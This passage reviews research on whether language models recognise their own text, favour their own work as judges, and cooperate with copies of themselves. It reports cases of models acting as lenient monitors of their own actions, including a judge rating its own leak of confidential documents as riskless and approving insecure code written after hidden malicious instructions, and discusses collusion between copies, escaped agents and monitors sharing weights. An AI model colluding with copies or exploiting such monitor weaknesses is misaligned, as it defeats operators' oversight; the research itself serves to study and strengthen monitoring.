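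In another experiment, Ackerman and Panickssery added the direction only to the words of a text as the model read them, not at the answering step. This could change which text in a pair the model chose as its own. The direction therefore affects how the model processes a text as well as which answer it gives.

The texts that activated the direction most strongly were cheerful and conversational, while those at the other end were unpleasant or technically dense. Companies train their chat models to write roughly the first kind of text and avoid the second, so the direction may largely respond to whether a text sounds like a good assistant. Since many companies' models sound like that, this would fit the earlier finding that Llama 3 could hardly tell its own writing from other chat models' once all the texts were the same length.

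Models from 2026 can also hold information about a text without using it in their answers, at least on the related question of whether a human or an AI wrote it. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, had GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 write German group-chat messages. Some imitated individual students, and some were revised after other students pointed out what still sounded artificial. GPT-5.4 called at most 7% of its own messages AI-written, and Claude at most 14%. Simple classifiers could separate human from AI text using the internal states of six open-weight models, but the models' answers often ranked the texts in the wrong order. On average, the post-training that turned these models into assistants made their answers worse at telling the two apart, although post-training can produce the entropy gap in another model.

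### Words that someone else inserted

Developers can write the opening of a model's reply and have the model continue from there. A model that notices this has recognized that it did not write part of its own turn.

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (January 2026), Lindsey tested whether Claude models could tell words they had meant to say from words forced on them. Lindsey showed Claude Opus 4.1 a sentence, asked for the first word that came to mind, and forced the answer to be a random word such as "bread". When asked whether it had meant to say that, Claude typically called it an accident. When Lindsey repeated the test but added the internal pattern for "bread" while Claude was reading the sentence, Claude became more likely to accept the word as intended, and sometimes made up a reason for having thought of it. Adding the pattern after the forced word had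 no similar effect. Claude seems to have checked the word against a trace of what it had been about to say.

The experiment used 50 sentence-word pairs, and the effect was strongest in Opus 4 and 4.1. Lindsey stresses that this kind of introspection is highly unreliable and that adding patterns to a model's internal state is unlike ordinary use.

G. and Lindsey found a similar check in Llama. In one example, they asked it to think of a food and explain why it was interesting, but started its reply with a few words about haggis. The model then finished the answer and reported whether someone else had written the beginning. Across five such topics, it gave "prefilled" a probability of 0.56 to 0.99. They then replaced the model's stored record of the open question with that of a question specifically about haggis. The reply stayed the same, but the probability of "prefilled" fell below 0.01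 for four topics and to 0.16 for the fifth, as if the model had planned to write about those topics from the start.

An opening that goes against the model's plan also raises its entropy, so the model might have been reporting its own surprise. G. and Lindsey tested this by applying only the part of the replacement that lay along the internal patterns for surprise and entropy, and the verdict didn't change. Applying the rest of the replacement reproduced the full effect. Explicit reports of inserted text therefore use a different mechanism from the one that links surprise to entropy. The replacement worked even after the reply was complete, so the model appears to make the comparison only when it has to give a verdict.

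A model's ability to notice inserted text would do little to help it recognize a copy of itself. It notices insertions by comparing the text with what it had planned to say, and that plan exists only in the conversation where it was about to speak. A message from another instance doesn't include the writer's plan. The model could draft its own reply and compare the two, but that would help only if it knew what question the writer had been answering.

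### One set of weights, many personas

In most of the experiments so far, both the writer and the reader were the default Assistant. G. and Lindsey also told all five models to write and read as pirates, and then as scientists. Each model still had its lowest entropy on its own text. They then had Llama write in each of eight personas and read each text in all eight. Entropy was lowest when the two personas matched, and lowest of all when both were the Assistant. A difference in persona therefore makes a text harder to predict even when the weights are identical.

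*The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (G., 2026) measured how this affects explicit claims of authorship, again with Llama-3.1-70B. The model read about 30 one-sentence news summaries from each kind of author and chose between "Me" and "Someone else".

| Writer of the summary | Probability that the Assistant answered "Me" |
|---|---|
| The Assistant | 0.85 to 0.88 |
| The same weights as a librarian | 0.89 |
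| The same weights as a pirate | 0.05 |
| The base model | About as high as for its own |
| Humans | Near zero |

The Assistant disowned nearly all the text that its own weights had produced in a pirate persona, yet it claimed to have written the text of the base model, which has different weights. It also correctly denied writing famous passages, such as lines from Shakespeare, even though its predictions had very low entropy as it read them, so its answers can't depend only on how predictable a text is.

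G. then tested 22 personas as both writers and readers. Each persona was more likely than any other to claim its own summaries, at an average rate of 0.78. Personas close to the Assistant, such as the professor and the librarian, tended to claim one another's work, and so did the more flamboyant ones. The claims weren't always mutual. The pirate claimed the dragon's summaries with probability 0.97, but the dragon claimed the pirate's with probability 0.30.

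G. proposes that a persona reaches its answer by a likelihood-ratio test. It compares how probable the text would be if it had written the text itself with how probable it would be if the Assistant had:

likelihood ratio = probability under the active persona / probability under the Assistant.

Suppose a sentence full of sea slang has a probability of one in a million under the pirate persona and one in a billion under the Assistant. The ratio is 1,000, so the pirate answers "Me". This works like a membership test in which the Assistant is the only alternative considered. It could explain why a pirate claims a dragon's summary. The text may be much more probable under the pirate persona than under the Assistant, and the comparison leaves out the dragon. G. suggests that the model compares against the Assistant because every persona instruction modifies that default, whereas nothing in the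 conversation describes the dragon.

The evidence for this account is correlational. The most distinctive personas tended to claim a text more often when their entropy on it was further below the Assistant's. G. also tried each of 22 other personas as the reference in place of the Assistant, and the Assistant was still among the three best predictors for seven of the eight most distinctive personas. But something else, such as an odd style, could cause both the low entropy and the claim. G. did not alter the supposed comparison inside the model to see whether the answer would change, and calls the idea speculative.

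The account also leaves out the most important case, where the Assistant itself is judging. The top and bottom of the ratio are then the same, so the ratio is always 1. G. tried the base model as the alternative author, but that didn't fit either. The Assistant's claims fall as a persona's internal state gets further from its own, with a correlation of −0.88, but this doesn't explain how the Assistant decides.

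One of G.'s experiments intervened in the model by pushing its internal state along the main direction associated with entropy. This moved the probability of "Me" from about 0.99 to about 0.05, for both the model's own summaries and human ones. Most of the effect came from pushing on the words before the summary. Pushing only on the summary's own words, in either direction, made the model deny writing its own summaries. Something related to entropy therefore influences claims of authorship, although it played no part in the reports of inserted text. Llama seems to use different processes to judge whether it wrote a summary and whether someone inserted words.

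### Weights, personas and goals

The signal in these experiments depends on both the writer's weights and its persona. The reader's entropy rises when a different model writes in the same persona, and also when the same model writes in a different one. None of the experiments shows that the signal depends on goals, because none compared writers with the same weights and persona but different goals. Llama's pirate and librarian, for example, both summarized news for the same researcher. Two librarians with the same weights could write the same sentence even if one worked for a rogue population and the other for its opponents.

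G. measured what happens when unusual instructions change how a member of a population writes. A default Assistant would almost always judge that text from a copy told to write like a pirate was not its own. Instructions can also change an agent's goal without changing its prose, for example by telling it to hide its activity from the server's owner. None of these studies measured that case, but the librarian result suggests that the Assistant would accept a copy's ordinary prose as its own whatever the copy's task was. The reader's persona also matters, since a member that had itself taken on the pirate persona would judge by a different standard.

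G. and Lindsey used short answers to simple questions. They don't know how the entropy gap behaves in a long-running agent's working record, where the model's own words alternate with tool outputs and files.

The other case is a lightly fine-tuned variant of the population's model. No study here measured whether the original would claim the variant's text as its own. Llama's tendency to claim its base model's summaries suggests that the original might, since Llama and its base model differ by all of post-training. But Zhou and colleagues' detector could usually distinguish Qwen's text from that of a DeepSeek model with the same base, though the DeepSeek model had been retrained far more heavily than a lightly fine-tuned variant.

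The closest measurement is of how well a fine-tuned variant recognizes its own writing. In *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment*, Tagade, Zhou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1, Qwen2.5-32B and Seed-OSS-36B on narrow sets of examples, such as bad medical advice or insecure code, that made them broadly misaligned. They then asked each variant to pick its own news summary from a pair. With one exception, accuracy fell close to the 50% expected from guessing. The GPT-4.1 variant trained on insecure code still usually identified itself correctly when asked who it was, but it could no longer pick out its own writing.

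The narrow training may have damaged the variants' ability to do the comparison task at all, rather than their ability to recognize their own style. It also made them misaligned, so the result may not apply to a variant with a harmless change, such as a warmer tone. A variant that can't recognize its own summaries might still write ones that the original model would identify as its own.

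## Do models favour their own work because it is theirs?

Developers often use one language model to grade the work of another. The judge model may rank chatbots, score outputs during training, or check an agent's code before it runs. It often has the same weights as the model it is grading, so a judge that grades its own text too generously could distort these rankings, scores and checks.

Several teams have found that models favour their own work when acting as judges. The reason is harder to establish, and it matters for predicting whether copies would take each other's side. A judge that makes the same mistakes as its copy is a poor monitor, but shared mistakes aren't evidence of loyalty.

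### Four reasons for a high mark

Suppose a judge calculates that a tank holds 40 litres, another model answers 50, and the judge votes for 40. If 40 is correct, the judge is right to prefer its own answer.

If 50 is correct, the judge may have made the same mistake when calculating and when marking. It would then vote for 40 no matter who had written it. A commenter on a forum post about the paper by Panickssery and colleagues pointed out that two instances of one model will tend to mark each other's answers correct for this reason, and that the same would happen if one person answered in one sitting and marked in another.

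The judge may also prefer short sentences or a particular layout that it uses itself, in which case it would reward any other author who wrote the same way. Or it may vote for the answer because it recognizes the answer as its own. Attributing the same words to someone else would change the judge's vote only in this last case.

Self-preference covers all of these undeserved votes, whatever their cause. Panickssery and colleagues set out to test the more specific hypothesis that models prefer their own text *because* they recognize it. This hypothesis depends on three premises.

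1. The model can tell its own text from other text.
2. Recognizing a text as its own makes the model rate it higher.
3. Better quality, shared mistakes and a familiar style don't explain the higher rating.

Most models recognize their own writing poorly without special training, which makes it hard to see how recognition affects their ratings. Panickssery and colleagues therefore trained models to recognize their own writing better.

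### Training models to recognize themselves

The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to pick out their own news summary from a pair, then asked them which of the two summaries they preferred. Each model's score was the average probability it gave to its own summary, so 0.5 means no preference.

On one-sentence summaries, GPT-3.5 scored 0.54 for recognition and 0.58 for preference before fine-tuning. Ten training examples raised the scores to 0.67 and 0.66, and 500 examples raised both to 0.90. Across all the fine-tuned models, the relationship between the two scores was roughly linear.

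They then looked for other explanations. Fine-tuning might have made the models better writers, giving them good reason to prefer their own summaries. But judges slightly preferred the original models' summaries over the fine-tuned models'. A few fine-tuned models wrote such poor summaries that the researchers left them out. The researchers also trained models on tasks unrelated to authorship, such as picking the summary with more vowels, and these models fell on the same line. The table gives GPT-3.5's scores after training and testing on articles from CNN and the Daily Mail.

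| What GPT-3.5 learned to do | Recognition | Preference |
|---|---:|---:|
| No fine-tuning | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| Pick its own summary | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Pick the more readable summary | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| Pick the longer summary | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| Pick the summary with more vowels | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| Always answer "1" | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Panickssery and colleagues take the control tasks as support for their hypothesis. But the two scores are nearly equal whatever the model learned, which suggests that a trained habit carries over from one question to the other. Both questions show the model the same two summaries and ask it to answer "1" or "2". The model trained to answer "1" evidently did so for both questions. The model trained to pick the longer summary may also have kept choosing by length, and the model trained on recognition may have learned to pick its own summary regardless of the question. If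 so, the straight line would not show that recognizing a text makes a model like it.

Llama 2's scores were less consistent. In one run, after training on length, it scored 0.54 for recognizing its own summaries but 0.80 for preferring them.

Recognition training can also change behaviour unrelated to rating. *Self-Recognition Finetuning can Reverse and Prevent Emergent Misalignment* reports that recognition training can undo the broad misbehaviour that follows some narrow training, while training in the same format to pick the longer summary has little effect. So even if a model's ratings change after recognition training, recognition may not be the cause.

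In a further experiment, which involved no training, Panickssery and colleagues labelled each summary with its source and then swapped the labels. This is close to the ideal test because it changes what the judge is told about authorship without changing the text.

| Summaries | Judge | Correct labels | Swapped labels |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| One sentence | GPT-4 | 0.73 | 0.32 |
| One sentence | GPT-3.5 | 0.61 | 0.46 |
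| One sentence | Llama 2 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Longer | GPT-4 | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| Longer | GPT-3.5 | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Longer | Llama 2 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

The scores measure the judge's preference for the summary it actually wrote. On one-sentence summaries, GPT-4 mostly chose whichever summary carried its own label. On longer ones, it mostly chose its own text whatever the label. Llama 2 ignored the labels altogether. GPT-4's large shift on the one-sentence summaries is the paper's best evidence that belief about authorship can change a judge's choice. But GPT-4 may have taken the label partly as a sign of quality, since it was the strongest model compared.

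Panickssery and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments don't fully validate the causal claim and didn't control for the true quality of the summaries. As some indirect evidence of bias, they report that when two models judged the same pairs, the shares the models gave themselves added up to more than 1, so in some pairs each must have preferred its own summary. But two judges with different tastes would do that too, even if neither knew which summary it had written.

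### Tasks with checkable answers

No answer key shows which of two summaries is better, so Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, used tasks with answers that can be checked: maths problems, multiple-choice questions from a general-knowledge test called MMLU, and programming tasks. Each of eleven open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families compared its own answers with those of the same seven rival models.

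Models that were better at a task were also better at judging answers to it. Strong models chose their own answers more often than weak ones did, and those choices were usually correct. In maths comparisons where exactly one answer was correct, when Qwen2.5-72B chose its own answer, it was right about 97% of the time.

However, on the questions that Qwen got wrong and its rival got right, Qwen still chose its own answer 86% of the time in maths and 73% of the time on MMLU. Larger models tended to do worse on this measure, though the trend was weaker for programming.

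Both results can hold at once because strong models make few mistakes. Suppose a judge is right on 95 questions out of 100 and its rival is right on the other five. The judge votes for itself on all 95 and on four of the five. Then 95 of its 99 votes for itself, or 96%, are correct, but it has also voted for itself on 80% of the questions it got wrong. Such a judge would look excellent on a benchmark but be nearly useless for monitoring its own work, which requires catching those mistakes.

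Chen and colleagues call these votes harmful self-preference. The votes are harmful whatever causes them, but they are weak evidence of favouritism, because a model that wrongly believes a tank holds 40 litres when it answers will probably still believe it when it votes. Judges voted for their own wrong answers less often when they reasoned step by step first, and least often when Chen and colleagues used versions trained for long reasoning. This also suggests that the judges were repeating their mistakes. More reasoning can catch an error, but it's less clear why it would weaken a preference for one's own work.

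### Comparing a judge's mistakes with other models' mistakes

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, designed a test to separate favouritism from poor judgement. A judge that can't solve a problem may be unable to tell a right answer from a wrong one, and if it guesses, it will vote for its own wrong answer half the time. It is therefore useful to compare how often it votes for its own wrong answers with how often it votes for *other* models' wrong answers. The test has four steps.

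1. Take a question that the judge answered wrongly and a second model answered correctly.
2. Show the judge both answers, in both orders, and record the average probability that it votes for its own.
3. Replace the judge's answer with a wrong answer from a third model and measure the vote again. If several other models got the question wrong, average over them.
4. Subtract the second vote from the first.

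surplus = vote for own wrong answer − vote for another model's wrong answer

For subjective tasks such as translation, a panel of other models decided which answer was worse.

On MMLU, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers an average vote of 62.0%. When other models' wrong answers replaced them, the average fell by 19.3 percentage points to 42.7%. More than two thirds of the 62.0% therefore remains when neither answer in the pair is the judge's own, and a test without this comparison would have wrongly counted all of it as self-preference.

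A tiny Qwen model with half a billion parameters was at the other extreme. When judging responses to general instructions, it gave its own inferior responses 49.8% and other models' inferior responses 50.0%. It was apparently guessing, and earlier methods would have counted its guesses as bias.

Roytburg and colleagues reran the experiments of four earlier studies, including those of Panickssery and Chen, for 54 combinations of judge and task. Outside news summaries, the average vote for a judge's own wrong answer was about 39%, which exceeded the comparison by about 5 points. In the introduction, they attribute 89.6% of measured self-preference to evaluator uncertainty. In the abstract, they apply this figure to the results that remain statistically significant, but the results table supports the introduction, since 89.6% is the average reduction across the 50 combinations outside news summaries.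 The remaining 10.4% is the part that exceeds the comparison.

Models varied widely around that average. The surplus was statistically significant in 28 of the 54 combinations and zero or negative in 21. It reached 23 points for Llama 3.3 70B on MMLU, while a small Llama model on the same test favoured other models' wrong answers over its own by 13 points. Larger models tended to have a larger surplus. The newest judge in the table, Llama 4 Scout, dates from April 2025, so if that trend has continued, current models may favour themselves more than the models in the table do.

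For news summaries, where the recognition hypothesis began, the surplus was negative in all four combinations. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 gave their own inferior summaries 18 to 23 points less than they gave other models' inferior summaries. This result fits poorly with the hypothesis, but the comparison may have been unfair to the older models. GPT-4's summaries were compared with those of newer models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B, and two summaries can lose to the same opponent even when one is much better than the other.

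A surplus can also arise without recognition. If the judge wrongly answered B and the other model wrongly answered C, the judge may favour its own answer because it still rates B as correct. Roytburg and colleagues checked this by using only other models that had given the same wrong answer as the judge. Averaged over maths, MMLU and programming, the surplus was then about 8 to 13 points for three of the largest judges, Qwen2.5-72B, Qwen2.5-32B and Llama 3.3 70B. For the other eight, it was near zero or negative.

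Those 8 to 13 points are hard to attribute to a shared mistake, since both answers contained it. The answers differed in the explanation or working that went with them. The judges might have recognized their own explanations or found explanations in their own style more convincing, and the test can't distinguish between these possibilities.

The team also repeated Chen and colleagues' experiment with step-by-step reasoning, and the benefit was less consistent. Compared with voting immediately, reasoning lowered the surplus for all five judges on MMLU but raised it for three of them in maths.

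### Rewording the answers

If judges favour their own answers because they recognize them, disguising the answers should reduce the bias. Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, tested this on multiple-choice questions about long stories and articles, with a short explanation accompanying each answer. The judges were DeepSeek-V3 and four smaller models from the Llama and Qwen families.

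Mahbub and Feng first looked at cases where the judge's own answer was wrong and the other model's was right. Judges tended to vote for the answer they identified as their own, with a correlation of 0.63. But the preference could be causing the identification, because models asked which answer they wrote often pick the one they think is best.

Another model then replaced two words of the judge's explanation with synonyms. Judges became worse at recognizing their own explanations and chose the rival's correct answer more often. Human annotators compared 500 of the explanations before and after the change and found no difference in quality. Changing a judge's own explanation also affected the judge much more than changing another model's explanation, which suggests that the new words mattered mainly to the model that had written the old ones.

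A similar experiment with computer code mostly gave the same result. Mahbub and Feng had a model rewrite faulty programs in a different style without changing what the programs did. Llama 3.3 70B then chose the correct rival program more often against five of six models. Llama 3.1 70B improved against three and stayed the same against the others.

These experiments show that surface wording affects the vote, but not that it does so by revealing the author. A model assigns higher probability to its own choice of words than to a synonym that another model picked, and it may prefer text that it finds more predictable. That preference would produce the same results even if the judge never inferred who wrote what.

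Mistral Small, one of the additional judges that Mahbub and Feng tested, picked out its own answer only 8% of the time when asked, yet voted for its own wrong answers about 73% of the time. Strong self-preference evidently doesn't require explicit recognition. Replacing words with synonyms lowered the 73% to 66%, while the recognition score fell only from 8% to 7%.

Mahbub and Feng next tried to disguise authorship more thoroughly by having the judge paraphrase the *rival's* answer, so that both answers would be in the judge's style. They expected self-preference to fall further, but both recognition and harmful self-preference rose. With the difference in style gone, the judges apparently relied on what the answers said, and they claimed as their own, and voted for, the answer they agreed with. Mahbub and Feng call this effect shared belief. Rewording therefore cannot remove self-preference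 completely, because a judge has to use its own beliefs about what is correct.

To test whether style or belief mattered more, the researchers swapped the explanations. They paired the option the judge had chosen with an explanation written by the rival, and the rival's correct option with one written by the judge. The three stronger judges moved towards the correct option when their own words supported it, while the weaker ones moved away from it. So familiar wording could outweigh a judge's original opinion, though stronger models may also write better explanations, which would justify the shift.

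Outside the paper, Mahbub and Feng have also claimed that training a model to recognize itself triples its rate of collusion, but the paper contains no training experiment that could support that figure. They use "collusion" to mean that a judge chooses its own wrong answer over a correct one, which requires no second agent or common aim. Even if the figure is right, it doesn't mean that trained copies are three times as likely to work together against their operators.

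### Going easy on an action just taken

A judge's leniency can also depend on where an action appears in the conversation. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI rate actions such as code changes and leaked emails for correctness or risk. In the baseline, the judge saw the action in a fresh conversation, as part of the user's message. In the other conditions, the action appeared in the judge's own turn, and the judge rated it in either the same reply or the next one.

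The judges were more lenient when the action appeared in their own turn. In one setting, this made them five times as likely to approve insecure code that a model had written after following malicious instructions hidden in its files. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking confidential documents as 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh conversation, but as 0 when it had just leaked them itself. Large changes toward harsher ratings were five to ten times less common.

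The models were most lenient towards bad work, which made their ratings less useful as well as higher. When GPT-5 rated its own code changes in a fresh conversation, a randomly chosen working change had a 99% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen broken one. That chance fell to 92% when GPT-5 rated each change in the turn after writing it, and to 89% when it gave the rating in the same reply. Giving the models more room to reason didn't reliably help.

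The action was the same in each comparison, so its quality and style can't explain why the rating changed. For code, position alone doesn't explain it either, because leniency was much weaker, and often absent, when the researchers placed another model's work in the judge's turn. In some risky computer-use scenarios, though, judges were lenient even towards actions they hadn't generated. Khullar and colleagues conclude that the models recognize their own actions in some way, and that having produced an action works like a commitment that biases later judgement.

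Simply telling the judge that it had written the code had little effect. Average risk ratings for the same insecure code typically stayed within half a point on a ten-point scale whether the prompt named the judge as the author, named another model or named nobody. This is a newer and broader version of the swapped-label test, and it gives much less support to the idea that a model rates a text higher when it believes it wrote it.

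The result also makes it less likely that the leniency extends to copies. A copy's work would normally reach the judge in a user's message or a tool's output, as in the baseline, where the judges were stricter even towards work the same model had produced. The experiment doesn't rule out some favouritism in that setting too, but the extra leniency came from the judge having just taken the action in the same conversation, which an agent reviewing a copy's work hasn't done.

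### From a high rating to taking sides

These judges had no partner and nothing to give up or gain by favouring an answer. In most of the experiments, they also had no information about who had written it. Their votes for familiar answers are therefore weak evidence about whether a model would share resources with a copy of itself or disobey an operator to help it.

A copy could still benefit from the bias without anyone intending it. If an agent's monitor runs on the same weights, it may approve the agent's faulty plan because it would have made the same mistake. Khullar and colleagues describe their result as a collusion-like failure, but think it unlikely to have the same causes as deliberate collusion between models. The damage to operators could be just as great, though the remedy is simpler. A monitor with different weights is less likely to share the agent's mistakes, and one that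 reviews each action in a fresh conversation avoids the leniency a model shows toward an action it has just taken.

The bias would also be a poor guide for an agent trying to find its copies. Suppose Qwen2.5-72B assumed that every MMLU answer it voted for came from a copy. On the questions it got wrong, it would accept 62.0% of answers from copies and 42.7% of answers from other models, a likelihood ratio of about 1.5. If half of the authors were copies, a vote in favour would raise the probability that the author was a copy from 50% to 59%. Even that small gain would disappear if the impostor had the same weights and wrote in its usual style.

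## Do models cooperate more with an agent they believe is a copy?

Researchers who study cooperation between models usually have them play the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players choose at the same time, without talking, whether to cooperate or defect. The table shows one player's points under a common set of payoffs.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---:|---:|
| Player cooperates | 3 | 0 |
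| Player defects | 5 | 1 |

Defecting earns a player more whatever the partner does (5 points instead of 3 if the partner cooperates, 1 instead of 0 if the partner defects). But if both defect, each gets 1 point instead of the 3 they would have got by both cooperating. In the one-shot version the players never meet again, so neither can punish the other later.

### The argument for cooperating with a copy

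Suppose the partner is a copy that has received the same prompt. An argument for cooperating then runs as follows.

1. The players have the same weights and the same prompt, so they will probably make the same choice.
2. If one player cooperates, that is therefore evidence that the other is cooperating too, and the same goes for defecting.
3. A player should pick the action that gives it the highest expected score, counting what the action reveals about the partner as well as what it causes.
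4. Mutual cooperation pays 3 points and mutual defection pays 1, so the player should cooperate.

The argument depends only on the player's own score, so the player needn't care about its copy or share its goals. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) connects this reasoning with Douglas Hofstadter's 1985 idea of "superrationality". The paper notes that philosophers long treated the idea as a curiosity because two people are rarely alike enough for it to apply. Two AI agents, however, may use the same system to decide.

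The third step is controversial. Evidential decision theorists accept it because they judge an action by the outcomes that are likely given that one takes it. Causal decision theorists count only what the action causes, and one player's choice doesn't cause the other's. If the partner cooperates with some fixed probability q, cooperating earns 3q on average and defecting earns 5q + (1 − q), or 1 + 4q. Defecting is therefore better by 1 + q, whatever q is. A causal decision theorist can agree that two copies will probably make the same choice, and even expect both to get 1 point, while denying that cooperating would have changed the partner's choice.

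An evidential decision theorist still has to ask how likely a match is, and what the partner will do if it doesn't match. Let p be the probability of a match. If a partner that doesn't match does the opposite, then

expected points from cooperating = 3p

expected points from defecting = p + 5(1 − p) = 5 − 4p,

and cooperating pays when p is above 5/7, or about 71%. But perhaps the partner copies the player's choice with probability p and otherwise defects regardless. Cooperating still earns 3p, while defecting now earns exactly 1, because a defector never meets a cooperator. Cooperating then pays when p is above 1/3. A player that puts p at 50% should therefore defect under one assumption and cooperate under the other.

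Sharing weights does not guarantee a high p. Kundu and colleagues note that an exact match would also require the same prompt, surrounding software and quantization (rounding of the weights to save memory). Two copies that bargain for opposite sides have different prompts, so they satisfy the first step of the argument poorly. The argument also requires both players to face the same choice. They don't if an escaped agent's supposed copy asks where it keeps its backups, because only the escaped agent has a secret to reveal.

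### Telling a model that it is playing itself

*The AI in the Mirror* (Long and Teplica, 2025) tested whether models behave differently when told that their partner is themselves. It used a public goods game, which resembles a Prisoner's Dilemma with degrees of cooperation. In each of 20 rounds, every player received 10 points and put between 0 and 10 of them into a pool. The researchers multiplied the pool by 1.6 and divided it evenly. With two players, each contributed point returns 0.8 to each player, so the contributor loses 0.2 and the partner gains 0.8. Each player earns 16 points a round if both contribute everything, compared with 10 if neither contributes.

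GPT-4o played Claude Sonnet 4, and Llama 4 Maverick played Qwen3. The researchers told each model either that it was playing "another AI agent" or, falsely, that it was playing a model with its own name. They also told it to prioritize collective welfare, told it to prioritize its own payoff, or gave it neither instruction. They ran 100 games for each combination of instructions. For games in which both players had the same instruction, the table shows how many more points per round a model contributed when it was told its partner had its own name.

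| Model | Study | Both collective | Both neutral | Both selfish |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o | First | −2.3 | +0.5 | +3.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | First | −0.4 | +0.5 | +3.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | First | −1.1 | +0.2 | +2.0 |
| Qwen3 | First | −2.8 | +0.1 | +2.6 |
| GPT-4o | Second | −0.5 | +0.3 | +0.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Second | −0.3 | +0.2 | +0.5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Second | +0.4 | −0.2 | −0.5 |
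| Qwen3 | Second | −0.1 | −0.4 | −0.6 |

In the first study, the name mostly made models told to be selfish more generous and models told to serve the common good less generous. The largest change was 4.2 points, when a selfish Qwen3 played a collective Llama 4. When both players had neutral instructions, the name changed contributions by about half a point or less. A general tendency to favour oneself does not easily explain this pattern. Long and Teplica suspect that the name changed what models assumed about their partner's abilities, since some models wrote that both players were AIs with similar reasoning skills. A model told to serve the common good might then have expected a shrewder opponent and contributed less.

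In the second study, no change exceeded 1.3 points. Another model had reworded the instructions, and the researchers had also stopped reminding players each round whom they were facing and asking for their reasoning, so it isn't clear which revision mattered most. They dropped the reminders partly because Sonnet 4 had occasionally treated them as suspicious. In one game it counted the reminders, and by the seventh it interpreted them as emphasis on the competitive side of the game.

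The models may not have recognized the name as their own. Sonnet 4 once took "Claude Sonnet 4" as a sign that it was playing another AI rather than a human. The first two studies also never gave the partner a different model's name, so naming any model might have had the same effect.

In the third study, four real copies of a model with identical instructions played one another, in 50 games for each setting. The players were copies whether or not the researchers told them so, so any difference came from the information. Collective Sonnet 4 players contributed up to almost 2.5 points more when told they were playing copies, whereas players with the same instruction had contributed less when told in the two-player games. Selfish Qwen3 players also contributed up to 2.5 points more, but selfish Llama 4 players stopped contributing earlier, and GPT-4o showed no significant change. Seven of the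 12 comparisons were statistically significant. Being told about a copy can evidently change a model's behaviour, but the direction depends on the model, its instructions and the set-up.

### Stating how similar the partner is

A model name is a vague hint about how a partner will choose. Kundu and colleagues gave nine models a more direct signal of similarity in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. They told each model that the other agent's decision-making was, for example, 60% similar to its own, and explained that this referred to how the two reason and reach conclusions about the same problem. They also told it that each agent was trying to maximize its own points and that the other agent had the same information. The researchers varied the percentage from 0 to 100 in steps of ten and sampled each decision ten times.

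Without any mention of similarity, every model except the old GPT-4o defected essentially every time. As the stated similarity rose, six models went from always defecting to always cooperating, reaching full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%: Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level, and GPT-4o chose fairly randomly throughout. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at 80% similarity, but its cooperation fell to zero as the stated similarity rose further. With ten samples, that 70% has a standard error of about 15 points, but chance is unlikely to explain the whole rise and fall.

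The payoffs in this game were 3, 2, 1 and 0. Suppose similarity is the probability p that the partner makes the same choice as the model. If the partner otherwise defects, cooperating earns 2p on average and defecting earns 1, so cooperating earns more when p is above 50%. If the partner otherwise makes the opposite choice, the threshold is 75%. The models used both assumptions in their written reasoning, but the first was more common. At higher reasoning settings, Gemini switched from defecting to cooperating more sharply, close to the 50% threshold. When the researchers raised the benefit of having a cooperative partner, which lowers the threshold, Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma cooperated almost always from as little as 10% to 30% similarity.

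Claude's reasoning helps explain its odd curve. In one sample at 80% similarity, it calculated 1.6 expected points for cooperating and 1.4 for defecting, which is correct if a partner that doesn't match does the opposite. In another sample at 80%, it reasoned that both players would defect because both would see that defecting was better whatever the other did. At 100% similarity, Claude and GPT-5.4 mini both gave this second argument. They accepted that a perfectly similar partner would make the same choice as they did, and concluded that the partner would defect.

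Claude's answer also depended on the wording. When the prompt expressed the same numbers as how "different" the two agents were, Claude always defected. When the prompt named a test that had supposedly measured the similarity, Claude cooperated at high rates from about 60% upward, and its cooperation did not collapse at the highest similarity levels. Gemma cooperated much less under the "different" wording, and only when the stated difference was zero. A model's willingness to cooperate may therefore depend heavily on how it learns that its partner is a copy.

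Another model checked the models' written reasoning for 17 kinds of justification. It found appeals to individual gain in every setting, but concern for the players' combined welfare was mostly absent. Hofstadter's kind of reasoning became more common as similarity rose, reaching 96% in some cases. But the prompt had told the models to maximize their own points, so these results are weak evidence about whether they would care about a copy without that instruction.

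Models cooperated less with more players. In a three-player public goods game, Claude never cooperated, and DeepSeek and Gemma did so at most 42% of the time. Only Gemini still cooperated at high rates, when similarity was 60% or higher. One reason is that if each of two partners has a 50% chance of matching the model's choice and their choices are independent, both match only 25% of the time. A large group of copies would need either very high similarity or some other reason to cooperate, such as the prospect of meeting again.

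### Similarity scores that carry no information

A similarity score in a prompt is useful evidence only if it measures something relevant. Kundu and colleagues told five of the models that the score came from one of ten sources, which ranged from moral dilemmas and a personality test to die rolls and coin tosses. The source made little difference to most of them. Gemini and Claude cooperated even when the score supposedly compared two sequences of random numbers. DeepSeek and Gemma recognized such scores as noise but still cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time, respectively, when the score was 100%.

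Gemini, Grok and Qwen cooperated even when the prompt said only that a similarity score existed but was currently unavailable. They were apparently responding to the suggestion that somebody had compared the two agents, and an impostor could easily make that suggestion.

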